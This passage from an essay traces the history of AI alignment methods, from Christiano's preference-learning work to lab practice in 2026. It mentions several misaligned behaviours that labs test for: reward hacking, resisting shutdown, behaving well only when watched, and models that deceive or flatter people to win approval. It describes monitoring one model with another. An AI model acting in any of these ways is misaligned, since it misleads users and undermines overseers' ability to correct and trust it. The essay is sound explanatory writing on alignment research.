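The method didn't need a theory of Friendly AI, and it doesn't use a proof, a fixed utility function or a definition of human values. But Christiano's earlier thinking about alignment did make a difference. In 2012 he had written about "indirect normativity", the strategy of giving an AI a way to find out what people value instead of a list of values, and Bostrom cites that essay in *Superintelligence*. Asking people to choose between clips is a very modest version of the same strategy. In a 2023 essay Christiano wrote that he had worked on the method because it was the simplest plausible approach to alignment and because he wanted practice before trying harder ones. An engineer who only wanted better robots might have invented it anyway, as Akrour more or less had, but would have had less reason to try it on language models as a safety measure.

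The summits' contribution is smaller still. Legg spoke at the 2010 summit and co-wrote the 2017 paper, but his talk was about measuring intelligence, with a measure in which the reward is already given. The 2017 paper is about where the reward should come from. The strongest connection is DeepMind, which employed Legg and Leike and which the 2010 summit helped to start early.

### What the laboratories do

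Alignment practice at the main laboratories in 2026 is much closer to the two machine learning papers than to anything the Singularity Institute proposed. Developers still use comparisons between outputs to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that does what people ask. AI models now make many of those comparisons, following written principles. Developers also train models on tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the answer. They look for reward hacking and for behaviour that changes in new situations, and use one model to watch another. Selman had also suggested this kind of monitoring, with separate AI modules that "watch" over a running system.

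Burden et al. say that alignment research turned from theory to experiments in the years just after *Superintelligence*, and credit both the book's publicity and the success of deep learning. Deep learning deserves more of the credit for the methods, because nobody could run alignment experiments on capable language models before they existed. The older theory now mainly influences what developers test for, such as whether a model will resist being switched off or behaves well only when there are signs that it is being watched, which are behaviors Omohundro and Bostrom described.

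The older theory also explains what is wrong with the newer method. A reward model learns what people approve of, and people approve of flattery and of confident mistakes they can't detect. Yudkowsky had warned Karnofsky in 2012 that a tool might deceive its user to win approval, and the robot hand in front of the camera did something similar by accident. The problem gets worse as models improve and their work becomes harder to judge than a backflip. Few people can tell which of two long proofs is correct, so their choice between them is little better than a guess.
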